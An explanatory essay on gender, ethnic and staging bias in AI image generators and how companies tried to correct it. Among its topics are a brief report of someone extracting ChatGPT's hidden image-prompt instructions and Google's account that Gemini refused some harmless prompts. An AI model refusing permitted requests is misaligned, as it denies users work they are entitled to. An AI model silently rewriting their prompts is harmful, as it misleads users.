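| A person of nonbinary gender | 0.41 |
| A person from Europe | 0.71 |
| A person from North America | 0.68 |
| A person from Africa | 0.43 |
| A person from Asia | 0.41 |

The geographical gaps are wide, but the gap between men and women is small, and a similarity score cannot be converted into a share of men. The two researchers also judged pairs of pictures by eye, and their judgements agreed well with the scores. The generator's safety filter blocked some pictures of women, which led to an unplanned finding. A separate detector gave pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77 for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.16 for British women.

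*Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues (2023), covered 150 occupations and did not sort pictures by gender or race, a practice some researchers object to. Later researchers summarise its results differently. Gupta and Brown describe a pervasive dominance of men and white people, while Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, report that the generators reflected American labour demographics but underrepresented marginalised groups. The summaries are compatible, because a generator can come close to the makeup of the American workforce and still show mostly white people, and mostly men in many jobs.

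Two other audits from 2023 widened the method. Bloomberg analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) covered personality traits and everyday situations as well as occupations. It used both human and automated labels for images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

### Which findings still hold

The bias toward white people persists in newer models. Of the 1,600 people that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated for Balestri, the software classed none as Black or Asian. It classed 38 of the 1,600 from GPT Image 1.5 as Black and six as Asian. In Gupta and Brown's audit of four Stable Diffusion models, the share of white people rose from 56.7 percent in version 1.5 to 62 percent in version 3 Medium.

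GPT Image 1.5 still usually shows a man when prompted for "a person", but Gemini usually shows a woman. Both products mostly generate young adults, with an average apparent age of 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini, and rarely show children or old people.

Stable Diffusion models still show almost only men as programmers, construction workers and firefighters. But the early finding that generators exaggerate a job's existing gender imbalance does not hold for jobs done mostly by women. Across ten such jobs, 57.6 percent of the people in Gupta and Brown's pictures were men, and 80 to 92 percent of the cleaners were men. Kim and colleagues similarly found that guidance strengthened male majorities far more reliably than female ones.

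The housekeepers in Bianchi and colleagues' images were all women, so the change from "housekeeper" to "cleaner" may account for some of this. Gupta and Brown also ran their face software with a setting that lets it label a picture even when it finds no face, so some labels may describe someone's back or a blurred figure.

In the largest recent audit by hand, Porikli and Porikli collected 24,000 images on 160 topics, with 8,000 each from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Flux-1 and Google image search, and had several people label them. Beyond jobs, the topics included emotions, families, places, religions and life events. Flux-1 showed men in 98 percent of its pictures of high-income roles and 80 percent of those of low-income roles.

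Porikli and Porikli also found that the generators still default to Western places. Of the pictures of towns described in positive terms, such as "beautiful", 99 percent were Western in both generators, compared with about 62 percent in Google's results. Every wedding from Stable Diffusion was Western. Google's results showed much less racial bias than the generators', though they also leaned towards men for negative descriptions. The study's smaller differences may be unreliable because its text and tables sometimes disagree. For example, the text puts the share of Middle Eastern people in pictures of terrorists above 90 percent for both generators, but the table gives 67 percent for Flux-1.

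In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested two newer products, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. They took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of real university courses, made 10 pictures per prompt with each product, and had two people agree on every label. The shares below come from adding up their counts.

| | GPT Image 2 | Imagen 4 |
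|---|---|---|
| Men among people shown alone | 93% | 76% |
| Men among people shown in groups | 52% | 64% |
| Pictures of one person in which that person is light-skinned | 84% | 95% |

Most of the groups from GPT Image 2 were also mixed in skin tone, so both products produce more varied people when the prompt asks for a team. A user who asks for one software engineer gets the older default, and anyone who looks at the pictures one at a time sees it too.

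Men are about 74 percent of computer science undergraduates in the United States, almost exactly their share of Imagen 4's lone figures in the table. This overall match hides a sharp gender split between activities. None of Imagen 4's 48 lone programmers was recognisably a woman, while all ten of the people it showed alone using AI were women. GPT Image 2 made all ten of its lone AI users men.

Other audits of 2026 products also find large differences between companies. *EmergencyBias* (2026) scores seven generators for skew in gender, age and skin tone in their images of emergencies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall score, 17.55, and the open model Qwen-Image-2512 had the highest, 37.12. Gender was the most skewed trait on average and the one on which the generators differed most.

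### Problems with the method

Balestri's classifier put all 3,200 people into one of two gender categories, so his audit could not have detected an androgynous person however often the generators drew one. Entezami and colleagues' labellers had a separate category for androgynous people and used it. The ethnic categories are equally coarse and mostly American. A classifier trained on photographs may also misread generated faces.

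Filtering can remove pictures that would weaken a finding. Girrbach and colleagues wanted one gender per picture, so they excluded pictures that showed a man and a woman together. This and their other filters left about 2.3 million of 3.2 million pictures. The remaining pictures were strongly divided by gender, with women in 88 percent of those of baby care and 3 percent of those of lawn mowing. Entezami and colleagues' results suggest that recent generators are most balanced in mixed groups, so a count that omits these groups probably overstates how skewed a generator's pictures are overall.

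Few people type the prompts that auditors use. A prompt like "A photo of the face of a housekeeper" makes labelling easier, but someone illustrating an article would probably want the picture to show a room. Short prompts reveal defaults well because they leave the most unspecified, but they are a poor guide to what a user sees after describing a scene in detail. The effect of wording may be growing. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of men for a given occupation varied more between phrasings in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium than in any earlier version.

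Many products also expand a short prompt with a language model before generating the image, so an audit may measure the language model's biases along with the generator's. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives examples in which "a cab driver" became a man with a "weathered face" and a worn leather jacket, and "a home health aide" gained warm lighting, soft furnishings, a slightly blurred background and a "kind, empathetic expression". The second expansion reads like a brief for a stock photographer, and it added those conventions before the image model received the prompt.

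Audit results go out of date quickly. Balestri tested GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026, and OpenAI replaced it with GPT Image 2 within months. Outsiders can't repeat an audit once a company withdraws the product. Open models stay available, so audits of them can still be checked, and people still use the older models. Gupta and Brown found more skew in Stable Diffusion XL, one of the most widely adopted versions, than in its predecessors or its successor.

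Standard bias metrics may not capture what bothers people. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) built a website where users judged the bias in pictures from five generators, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3. The standard metrics only partly agreed with the users' ratings.

### Pose, expression and setting

Stock conventions are easiest to see in staging, which counts of men and women barely measure. Smiles are the simplest feature of staging to count. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examines 602 pictures of people at work from DALL-E 3 and Ideogram. Of the 192 women, 72.9 percent were smiling, compared with 29.5 percent of the 410 men. Expressions were mostly positive in the stock photographs of teenagers that Thurlow and colleagues studied, so in this respect the generated women look more like stock models than the generated men do.

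The most careful audit of staging is *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). It asked four open generators for "a man" and "a woman" doing the same job, across 20 occupations. Each pair started from the same random noise, so any difference within a pair came from the one changed word. Because the prompts named the person's gender, the audit did not measure which gender the generators show by default.

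Earlier audits of staging had mostly looked for features chosen in advance, such as smiles. Chakraborty and colleagues instead had a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, describe each person's activity, gaze, clothes and so on without guessing their gender. They turned the recurring descriptions into a fixed list and checked every picture against it. To separate the effect of the job from that of gender alone, they compared the results with portraits that had no occupation in the prompt:

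role-specific gap = (women − men, with the job named) − (women − men, with no job named)

If 50 percent of female chefs and 80 percent of male chefs are cooking, and nobody in the plain portraits is doing anything, the gap is (50 − 80) − (0 − 0) = −30 percentage points, all of it due to the word "chef".

All four generators more often showed men working and women posing, idle or framed as portraits. One of them, PixArt-Σ, showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 jobs. The generators also gave men the tools of the job, such as the hose, the mop or the judge's gavel. The differences in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job, not in the plain portraits. They tended to be larger in jobs that few women do.

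Getty promoted pictures of female firefighters and engineers that showed in detail what the women were doing with their tools. The women in generated images look more like the older stock convention of a professional who smiles and does nothing in particular. This comparison cannot show where the generators learned that convention, since advertising and portrait photography use it too.

Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years, depending on the generator. In three of the four generators, the gap was wider in better-paid jobs.

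The differences in staging ran in the same direction across generators, but the jobs in which they were largest varied, so an audit of one generator is a poor guide to another. When jobs were ranked by the size of the difference, the correlation between any two generators' rankings was between 0.04 and 0.45. The audit relied on a single model for the descriptions, though the researchers checked them against separate software that detects objects and body positions. They did not test the current products from OpenAI or Google.

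*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that never mentioned looks. Americans who rated a sample of the faces on a scale from 1 to 7 gave photographs of real people an average of 3.1. They rated the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough pictures in the sample higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. The prompts asked for people facing the camera, so the audit cannot show how often generators choose that pose unprompted.

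The attractiveness gap between Midjourney's faces and real ones shrank from version 6 to version 8 when software rated the faces, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points when people rated them. Alvero and colleagues suggest that software trained on photographs may not detect what makes newer generated faces appealing, and they rely on the human ratings to measure how attractive people find the faces.

A simulated hiring exercise tested whether generated faces affect how people judge others. In it, 570 Americans rated job applicants whose profiles carried either ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or generated faces. Everyone also rated the same 12 real candidates. People who had seen the generated faces chose to interview 72.5 percent of those candidates, against 77.4 percent for those who had seen ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The generated faces were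 eight of the most attractive in earlier ratings, so a typical generated face might have a smaller effect or none.

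## Attempts to change the defaults

Developers have tried to change image generators' defaults at several stages. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) divides a generator's life into data acquisition, model design, deployment and the use of the pictures. Changes to the data or the model alter what the generator has learned. Changes made during deployment alter its settings or the user's prompt. They cost much less, which is probably why companies have relied on them.

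### Filtering and reweighting the data

Filtering the training data can make a default worse. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports a test in which the company trained an earlier generator, GLIDE, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men.

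OpenAI then counted words in the captions. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. The company suggested that the data might show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too. But these cuts seem too small to explain the missing female chief executives. If women and men had appeared equally often before filtering, the share of women afterwards would be

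0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.94) = 47.8 percent

The filters may have removed more women from some subjects than from others, or guidance may have exaggerated the difference.

To undo the damage, OpenAI gave every remaining picture a weight. A separate classifier estimated how likely a picture was to come from the full data rather than the filtered data:

weight = P(full | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so it counted four times as much in training. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values. OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the same weights, and its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model.

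The unfiltered model still showed mostly men as chief executives, and OpenAI did not try to correct that. The same arithmetic could also be used to reduce such imbalances. Seshadri and colleagues found women in 25 percent of the LAION pictures captioned "engineer", so counting each picture of a woman three times would produce an even split. The developer would first have to label the people in every picture. The generator would also train on the same few women three times as often, and if many of them were smiling with folded arms, it would learn that pose more strongly too.

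### Changing the model

A developer can also fine-tune a finished generator towards a target, such as equal numbers of women and men. In a simple version, the generator makes a batch of pictures for "a nurse", a classifier labels the people, and training reduces

loss = (share of women in the batch − target share)² + penalty for other changes

The penalty keeps the pictures from getting worse in other ways. This kind of training can change a default. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, preference tuning made the people in the pictures younger and more often female, though no one had asked for that. But the training changes only what the classifier measures, so using a classifier that labels only sex does not change the staging.

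*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a quicker method. The developer supplies two prompts, such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", and adjusts the layers that connect the prompt's words to the image so that the generator treats the first prompt like the second. The same edit could make "a doctor" behave like "a female doctor", though a developer who wanted doctors of both sexes would have to apply the edit only partially.

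Such edits may not reach every case. In Zaleska and colleagues' tests, other layers predicted a person's sex better. Balestri's results also varied widely between near-synonyms, so an edit to "a person" might not carry over to "someone".

When OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with 4o image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, it compared the two systems. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports results for prompts such as "a happy person", "a doctor" and "three construction workers".

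| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| White people, in pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |

DALL-E 3 showed a wider range of people than the older system, particularly in ethnicity, but it still showed a man about four times out of five when the prompt asked for one person. ChatGPT also rewrote the prompts, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the new model and the rewritten prompts.

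OpenAI also made 20 pictures for each prompt and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender. That share rose from 35 to 46 percent for pictures of one person. The test is lenient, because a prompt passes with 19 men and one woman. A generator that showed women only 5 percent of the time would pass the test on about 64 percent of prompts (1 − 0.95²⁰), so one gender must have been very rare for many of the prompts that failed.

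### Altering guidance

Lowering guidance weakens a lopsided default, but the images then match their prompts less closely. A developer can instead keep guidance strong and change the estimate the model makes without a prompt, as Kim and colleagues did when they shifted it towards men.

A larger shift could reverse a default, but it would affect every prompt at once. The table applies the earlier guidance formula, with w = 3, to two jobs. Without guidance, 80 percent of the nurses and 20 percent of the engineers would be women.

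| Women in pictures made without a prompt | Women among nurses | Women among engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 44% | 0.02% |

The guidance setting that comes closest to balancing men and women among the nurses removes almost all the female engineers. Real generators follow the formula only loosely, but correcting the imbalance through guidance would probably require a different setting for each job.

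OpenAI has also altered guidance to reduce unintended sexual content. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic in a park, sometimes produced sexualised pictures, especially of women. When a classifier flagged such a picture, the system generated it again, using the classifier to steer it away from sexual content. On prompts designed to provoke the problem, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7 percent. The method changed how women looked but did not address how often they appeared.

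### Hidden keywords in DALL-E 2

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a new technique to make the people in DALL-E 2's images better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

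The announcement did not explain the technique, but Andy Baio worked it out the same day with an unfinished prompt, "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some users' prompts without telling them, and that they had appeared in the images as the text on the signs.

In *A sign that spells*, Offert and Phan (2024) accept that the pictures became more varied after the change, but object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". The generator still produced white people unless a prompt specified otherwise, and they take the need for such a blunt fix as a sign of how firmly it had learned whiteness as a norm. They also think critics pay too much attention to gaps in training data and too little to the models themselves.

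The criticism is right about how the technique worked, though whether that matters depends on the aim. Adding words to the prompt is enough for someone who wants a varied set of firefighters for a brochure. But the correction disappears whenever the system fails to add those words, and it doesn't change what the generator has learned about how firefighters look.

### ChatGPT as the prompt writer

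With DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023, ChatGPT expanded a user's vague request into a detailed prompt that the user could read. Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding a blank sign and got a prompt for a "young East Asian male lawyer". Meyer notes that when asked for a "family", ChatGPT added a setting, such as a picnic, and a mention of diversity.

In the early trial of DALL-E 3, most of the people in the pictures looked white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the instructions ChatGPT follows when it rewrites prompts to specify more varied people. OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The scores are useful only for comparing those versions with one another.

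| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 60.8 |
| Tuned instructions | 64.0 |
| Tuned instructions, with a second rewrite by GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned instructions, with a second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 and cited speed as one reason. It acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to nonhuman things.

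*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) relays an account of the instructions that Derek Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. They required the model to specify the gender and ancestry of people in its image descriptions and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone from the instructions by January 2024.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began producing pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 generator. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini would not show white people. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating any people.

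The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had wanted people who asked for football players or someone walking a dog to see a range of ethnicities, but its tuning failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

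Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better testing and new launch procedures, according to Michigan Public (2024).

Raghavan blames "tuning" without saying whether Google had changed the model, the prompts or both. Offert and Phan describe the episode as prompt rewriting gone wrong. Meyer thinks the pictures probably matched their prompts, but that Google's software had added to the prompts first. That explanation fits, since a generator that follows an instruction to show soldiers of several ethnicities can be expected to follow it even when the soldiers are Nazis.

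### Objections to rewriting

The Gemini pictures were historically false in a harmful way, because a racially mixed Nazi army hides whom the Nazis persecuted and who did the persecuting. Offert and Phan call this an "undercorrection", although most people called it an overcorrection. In their view, the rewritten prompts produce pictures of a world where the injustice that the rewriting was meant to repair never happened.

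A system can avoid the clearest errors if it recognises historical prompts. OpenAI tested this with prompts such as "The founding fathers". The people in the images matched its expectations 92 percent of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97 percent with 4o image generation. Prompts that only hint at a period, such as "a nurse in a starched white cap", are harder to judge.

Another objection is that rewriting changes a request without telling the user. Popular AI reports a complaint from a developer who asked DALL-E 3 for a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities, and the developer asked how to leave ethnicity out. The site also cites a Microsoft Research study in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic rewriting removed 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage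 over DALL-E 2 on that task, though the figure covers all rewriting, including changes unrelated to ethnicity.

Even without prompt rewriting, an image generator makes choices that nobody requested, because it has to give the people it depicts some appearance. But a hidden rewrite of the prompt can also contradict details the user did give, and the user cannot see why. Showing the rewritten prompt, as ChatGPT did with DALL-E 3, answers much of this objection.

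The charge of tokenism is harder to answer. Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI's fix, made as DALL-E 2 went on sale, served the business more than racial justice. Drawing on the scholar Sara Ahmed, they describe it as a way to manage difference so that a company can carry on as usual.

The equal-probability rule shows how a fix can be tokenistic in its results as well as its motives. Suppose that a system assigns one of five ancestries at random to each person in a picture. In a picture of three friends,

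chance that all three share an ancestry = (1/5)² = 4 percent

chance that all three have different ancestries = (4/5) × (3/5) = 48 percent

Under the rule, only 1 in 25 pictures of two friends would show two Black friends. Real friends and relatives are the same race far more often than the rule would produce. It gives an even mix of people overall, but makes almost every group look like an advertisement for diversity.

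Phan and Meyer criticise the backlash against Gemini. Meyer reports that many right-wing accounts called its pictures "woke indoctrination", and quotes Phan calling the affair a study in "white paranoia". On this view, people who treat a white cast as neutral see bias only when white people are missing. The companies' uneven responses support this view to some extent. DALL-E 2 had depicted people in authority, such as chief executives, as white men 97 percent of the time, and OpenAI kept the product running while it looked for a fix, but Google withdrew Gemini's pictures of people within three weeks.

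But some complaints did not depend on a white norm. A Black user who asked for a white veterinarian was entitled to one, and a historian of any background could object to the soldiers. Phan accepts that the pictures may have been inaccurate. Her argument is about whose discomfort prompted a response, and it does not show that Google should have left the feature as it was.

### What OpenAI and Google document in 2026

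OpenAI now publishes less about representation than it did in 2025. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated April, covers sexual content, violence and biological risk but does not measure who appears in the pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, reports results for nine categories of harmful content but does not measure this either.

Images 2.0 continues prompt rewriting in a different form, with a new thinking mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before making the picture. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's programming interface automatically revises developers' prompts and returns the revised text. The revision could give the people pictured traits that the prompt didn't request, but developers can at least check the returned text for them.

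Google says it tests for representation. Google DeepMind lists this among its evaluations of Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and its *Imagen 4 Model Card* says specialist teams independent of the developers ran such tests on Imagen 4. Outside audits have had mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image performed best in *EmergencyBias*, but the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Balestri tested two years after Google's apology, drew almost everyone as white when the prompt didn't specify ethnicity.

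### Less stereotyped, more generic

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of prompt rewriting. The researchers gave 100 short prompts to DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI's Core model and made four pictures with each. A third of the prompts named a nationality, a third an occupation and a third a trait, such as "a rude person". The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to avoid stereotypes and ran them again.

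GPT-4o also scored the pictures. For each group of prompts, the researchers wrote a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture reinforced a stereotype about clothing, gender or background. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of questions answered yes:

SSI = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

where each x is 1 if GPT-4o found the stereotype and 0 if it did not.

| Prompts | Index before rewriting | Index after rewriting |
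|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Traits | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The index fell by half or more in every group. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and graded the results, which could make the rewriting look more effective than it was, but two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures by hand and agreed with its grades about 88 percent of the time.

The index can also fall while the person pictured stays the same, because each question counts equally. On the nine-question occupation list, the average picture went from about three stereotypes to one, and changes in clothing, background, props and gestures could account for most of that drop. The rewritten prompt for "a musician" still gave a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of alone in a studio. All the dietitians still looked like women, and all the furious people still looked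 like men.

Rewriting the prompts mostly changed the surroundings. The original pictures of a Bangladeshi person often showed markets and villages. The rewritten prompt asked for someone "confident", smartly dressed and "engaging with the viewer" in a city, and the new pictures showed skylines, social events and offices. Barve and colleagues acknowledge that the less stereotyped pictures were often more generic and less culturally specific. In the most extreme case, the index for "a felon" fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the pictures no longer had much to do with felons.

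The researchers then showed both sets to 17 people in the United States, who made 153 comparisons. They preferred the rewritten version in 72 (47 percent) and the original in 66 (43 percent), and had no clear preference in the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance. Several participants wanted more diversity but still found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined. One who had worked with people of colour said it had been hard to find good pictures of them, and thought AI could help.

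Instructions that are too mechanical can make images more varied while introducing a new racist story. *DebiasPI* (2025) gave DALL-E 3 a list of racial or gender attributes for pictures of people at work, and 93 of 200 pictures came out in two panels, showing a person before and after career success. In 14 of them the skin tone differed between panels, always changing from darker to lighter. If the direction were random, that would happen about once in 16,000 tries.

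### Balanced counts with stock staging

The phrase "a diverse group of smiling professionals" could be a rewritten prompt or a stock photo caption. When Barve and colleagues rewrote the prompt "a CEO", the image changed from a lone white man to a diverse, formally dressed group around a conference table. This would count as an improvement in any audit of perceived ethnicity, but the conference table is a standard stock photo setting, and the new image shows less of what a chief executive does.

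Part of the cause may be vocabulary. Stock contributors put words like "diverse" and "confident" in their captions because buyers search for them, and documentary photographers are less likely to do so. A generator may therefore have learned these words largely from stock photographs, and may respond to a request for diversity with the stock version of it. Nobody has tested this directly, but one could compare pictures made with "a diverse group of nurses" against pictures made with a plain list of the nurses' ethnicities.

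A rewriter that adds only a person's sex to a prompt can still introduce a convention. Changing "a firefighter" to "a female firefighter" can produce the kind of picture that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, in which men more often did the work and women posed. There would be more pictures of women, but many would show them standing next to a fire engine while men held the hose. Getty's Genderblend pictures of female firefighters avoided this.

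Audits can miss the problem because they mostly count people. Suppose that 95 of 100 generated nurses are women and 90 are smiling at the camera, and that after a correction 50 are women and 98 are smiling. With two categories for each trait, the normalised entropy that Rassin and colleagues use to measure variety rises from 0.29 to 1 for gender but falls from 0.47 to 0.14 for smiling at the camera.

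| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Smiling or not | 0.47 | 0.14 |

These figures are invented, but an audit that counted only women and men would show complete success even though the pictures had become more alike in every other way.

A rewriter could vary what people are doing as well as who they are, for example by asking for a male nurse changing a dressing on a crowded ward. This would avoid the stock pose but add details that the user never requested, which strengthens the objection to hidden changes. A designer illustrating an article about nurses' pay may also prefer the folded arms and the empty corridor, for the same reason that stock libraries sell so many pictures like that.

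## What a representative depiction could mean

Anyone who corrects a generator's defaults needs a target, but "representative" is too ambiguous to be one. The word has several meanings in statistics and politics, which would lead to different pictures of a nurse.

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what people mean by a "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, sum up the meanings they found. Some writers use the phrase only to praise their data. Others mean that nothing biased the selection, or that the sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion. Still others mean that the sample is typical or ideal of its kind, or that it covers the population by including at least one case from every relevant group. (The remaining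 use points to a sampling method that the writer describes later.)

A set of images that matched the American nursing workforce would show about 13 men in every 100 nurses. The typical American nurse is a woman, so a generator that always showed the typical nurse would never show a man. A set meant to cover the range of nurses would have to include some men, but in no particular proportion.

People also confuse the typical with the ideal. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) gives the example of *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and left its Black residents out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as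 a portrait of the nation. A stock photograph of a "typical" family can mislead in the same way, because the photographer picks models whom buyers will accept as typical.

The standard account of representation in politics is Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which defines representing as making something "present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists Pitkin's four views of representation. Good representatives resemble the people they represent on the descriptive view, have those people's acceptance on the symbolic view, and serve their interests on the substantive view. The formalistic view concerns how representatives get their position and who can remove them.

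Complaints about generated pictures usually concern resemblance, but the other views of representation apply too. A picture of a Black woman as a chief executive resembles some real chief executives, but if she is only smiling at the camera, the picture may do little to improve how people see Black women in business. Families in Lagos did not choose Google or OpenAI to depict them and cannot vote either company out.

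### Five aims and four prompts

A developer could reasonably aim for a generator that does any of the following:

- matches a real population, such as a country's nurses (mirroring)
- shows every group equally often (equal shares)
- shows every group at a reasonable rate (coverage)
- avoids stereotyped poses, expressions and settings, whatever the counts
- lets the user decide, by asking or by offering varied pictures

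Researchers mostly use the first two. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, calls them proportional representation and demographic parity. It adds a separate goal for image quality, that pictures of every group should be equally good. Google has used a test closer to coverage. Its report on an earlier generator, *Imagen 3* (2024), says pictures should reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse", and counts the prompts whose pictures all fall into a single category of age, gender or skin tone.

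The table applies the five aims to four prompts. The figures for nurses and chief executives are American, and the one for chief executives is about a decade old.

| Aim | "a nurse" | "a chief executive" | "a family in Lagos" | "a German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 87% women | 27% women | The city's own mix of incomes, faiths and households | Almost all white men |
| Equal shares | 50% women | 50% women | Many ethnic groups that are rare in Lagos | Half women, several ethnicities |
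| Coverage | Some men | Some women | Some rich and some poor families, some Muslim and some Christian | Depends on which groups count |
| Unstereotyped staging | Treating a patient | Visiting a factory, not posing by a window | At home or at work, not only in a market | An ordinary conscript, not a film villain |
| User decides | Offers both sexes | Offers both sexes | Asks about the home and the household | Asks about rank or front |

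For nurses, equal shares would show nearly four times as many men as the American workforce contains. Coverage asks for less, but someone has to say what rate is reasonable. One way is to ask how likely a user is to see at least one man among n pictures:

chance of at least one man = 1 − (1 − share of men)ⁿ

| Share of men among the generated nurses | In 4 pictures | In 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|
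| 5.4% (Stable Diffusion XL in Ding and colleagues' test) | 20% | 67% |
| 12.7% (the American workforce) | 42% | 93% |
| 50% (equal shares) | 94% | almost 100% |

Mirroring therefore provides coverage for a user who looks at 20 nurses, but usually not for one who looks at four. To show a man in every set of four, a system has to include one deliberately.

Averaging across prompts can hide bias. A generator that made every nurse a woman and every chief executive a man would produce equal shares of men and women across the two prompts combined. The Imagen 3 report warns that a test set with as many stereotypically feminine prompts as masculine ones can give a biased model a good score in this way. Equal shares therefore mean little unless they hold for each prompt separately.

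The prompt "a family in Lagos" specifies a population, but the usual demographic categories miss most of the variation within it. An audit that sorted people into white, Black, Asian and other would put nearly every family in one group, even though families in Lagos differ in language, religion, income, housing and the number of generations living together. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* points out that location also determines details that prompts leave out, such as what counts as breakfast, what the money looks like and which side of the car the steering wheel is on. An image of a Black family in a generic stock kitchen would pass the audit and still depict Lagos poorly.

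The soldier is the hardest case for equal shares, which would give a false account of who fought for Nazi Germany. Coverage is not much better. Suppose one German soldier in 1,000 had come from outside Europe. Mirroring would show such a man in one picture out of 1,000, but a coverage rule that every ethnic group must appear in at least 5 percent of pictures would show him in at least 50. Together, the pictures would give a false impression of how common such soldiers were, even though each one showed something possible.

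### Which population, and which traits

To mirror real demographics, an image generator needs a population to match, and most prompts do not name one. If someone in Manila types "a nurse", the system could match the Philippines, the world, the product's users or the country whose pictures dominate its training data. Matching the user's country means guessing where the user is and what the picture is for. Matching the world gives a mix of people that few real hospitals would have. Matching the product's users gives more weight to countries where more people can afford it.

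*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that makes the user choose which proportions its images should follow. The choices include equal shares, one country's figures, the world's figures and a mix the user specifies. A language model looks up the proportions, gives its sources and a confidence score, and writes a separate prompt for each group. In the paper's example for "doctor", it returns 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other, with a confidence of 0.82. No such statistics exist for a prompt such as "a happy person", so the system uses equal shares of six skin types.

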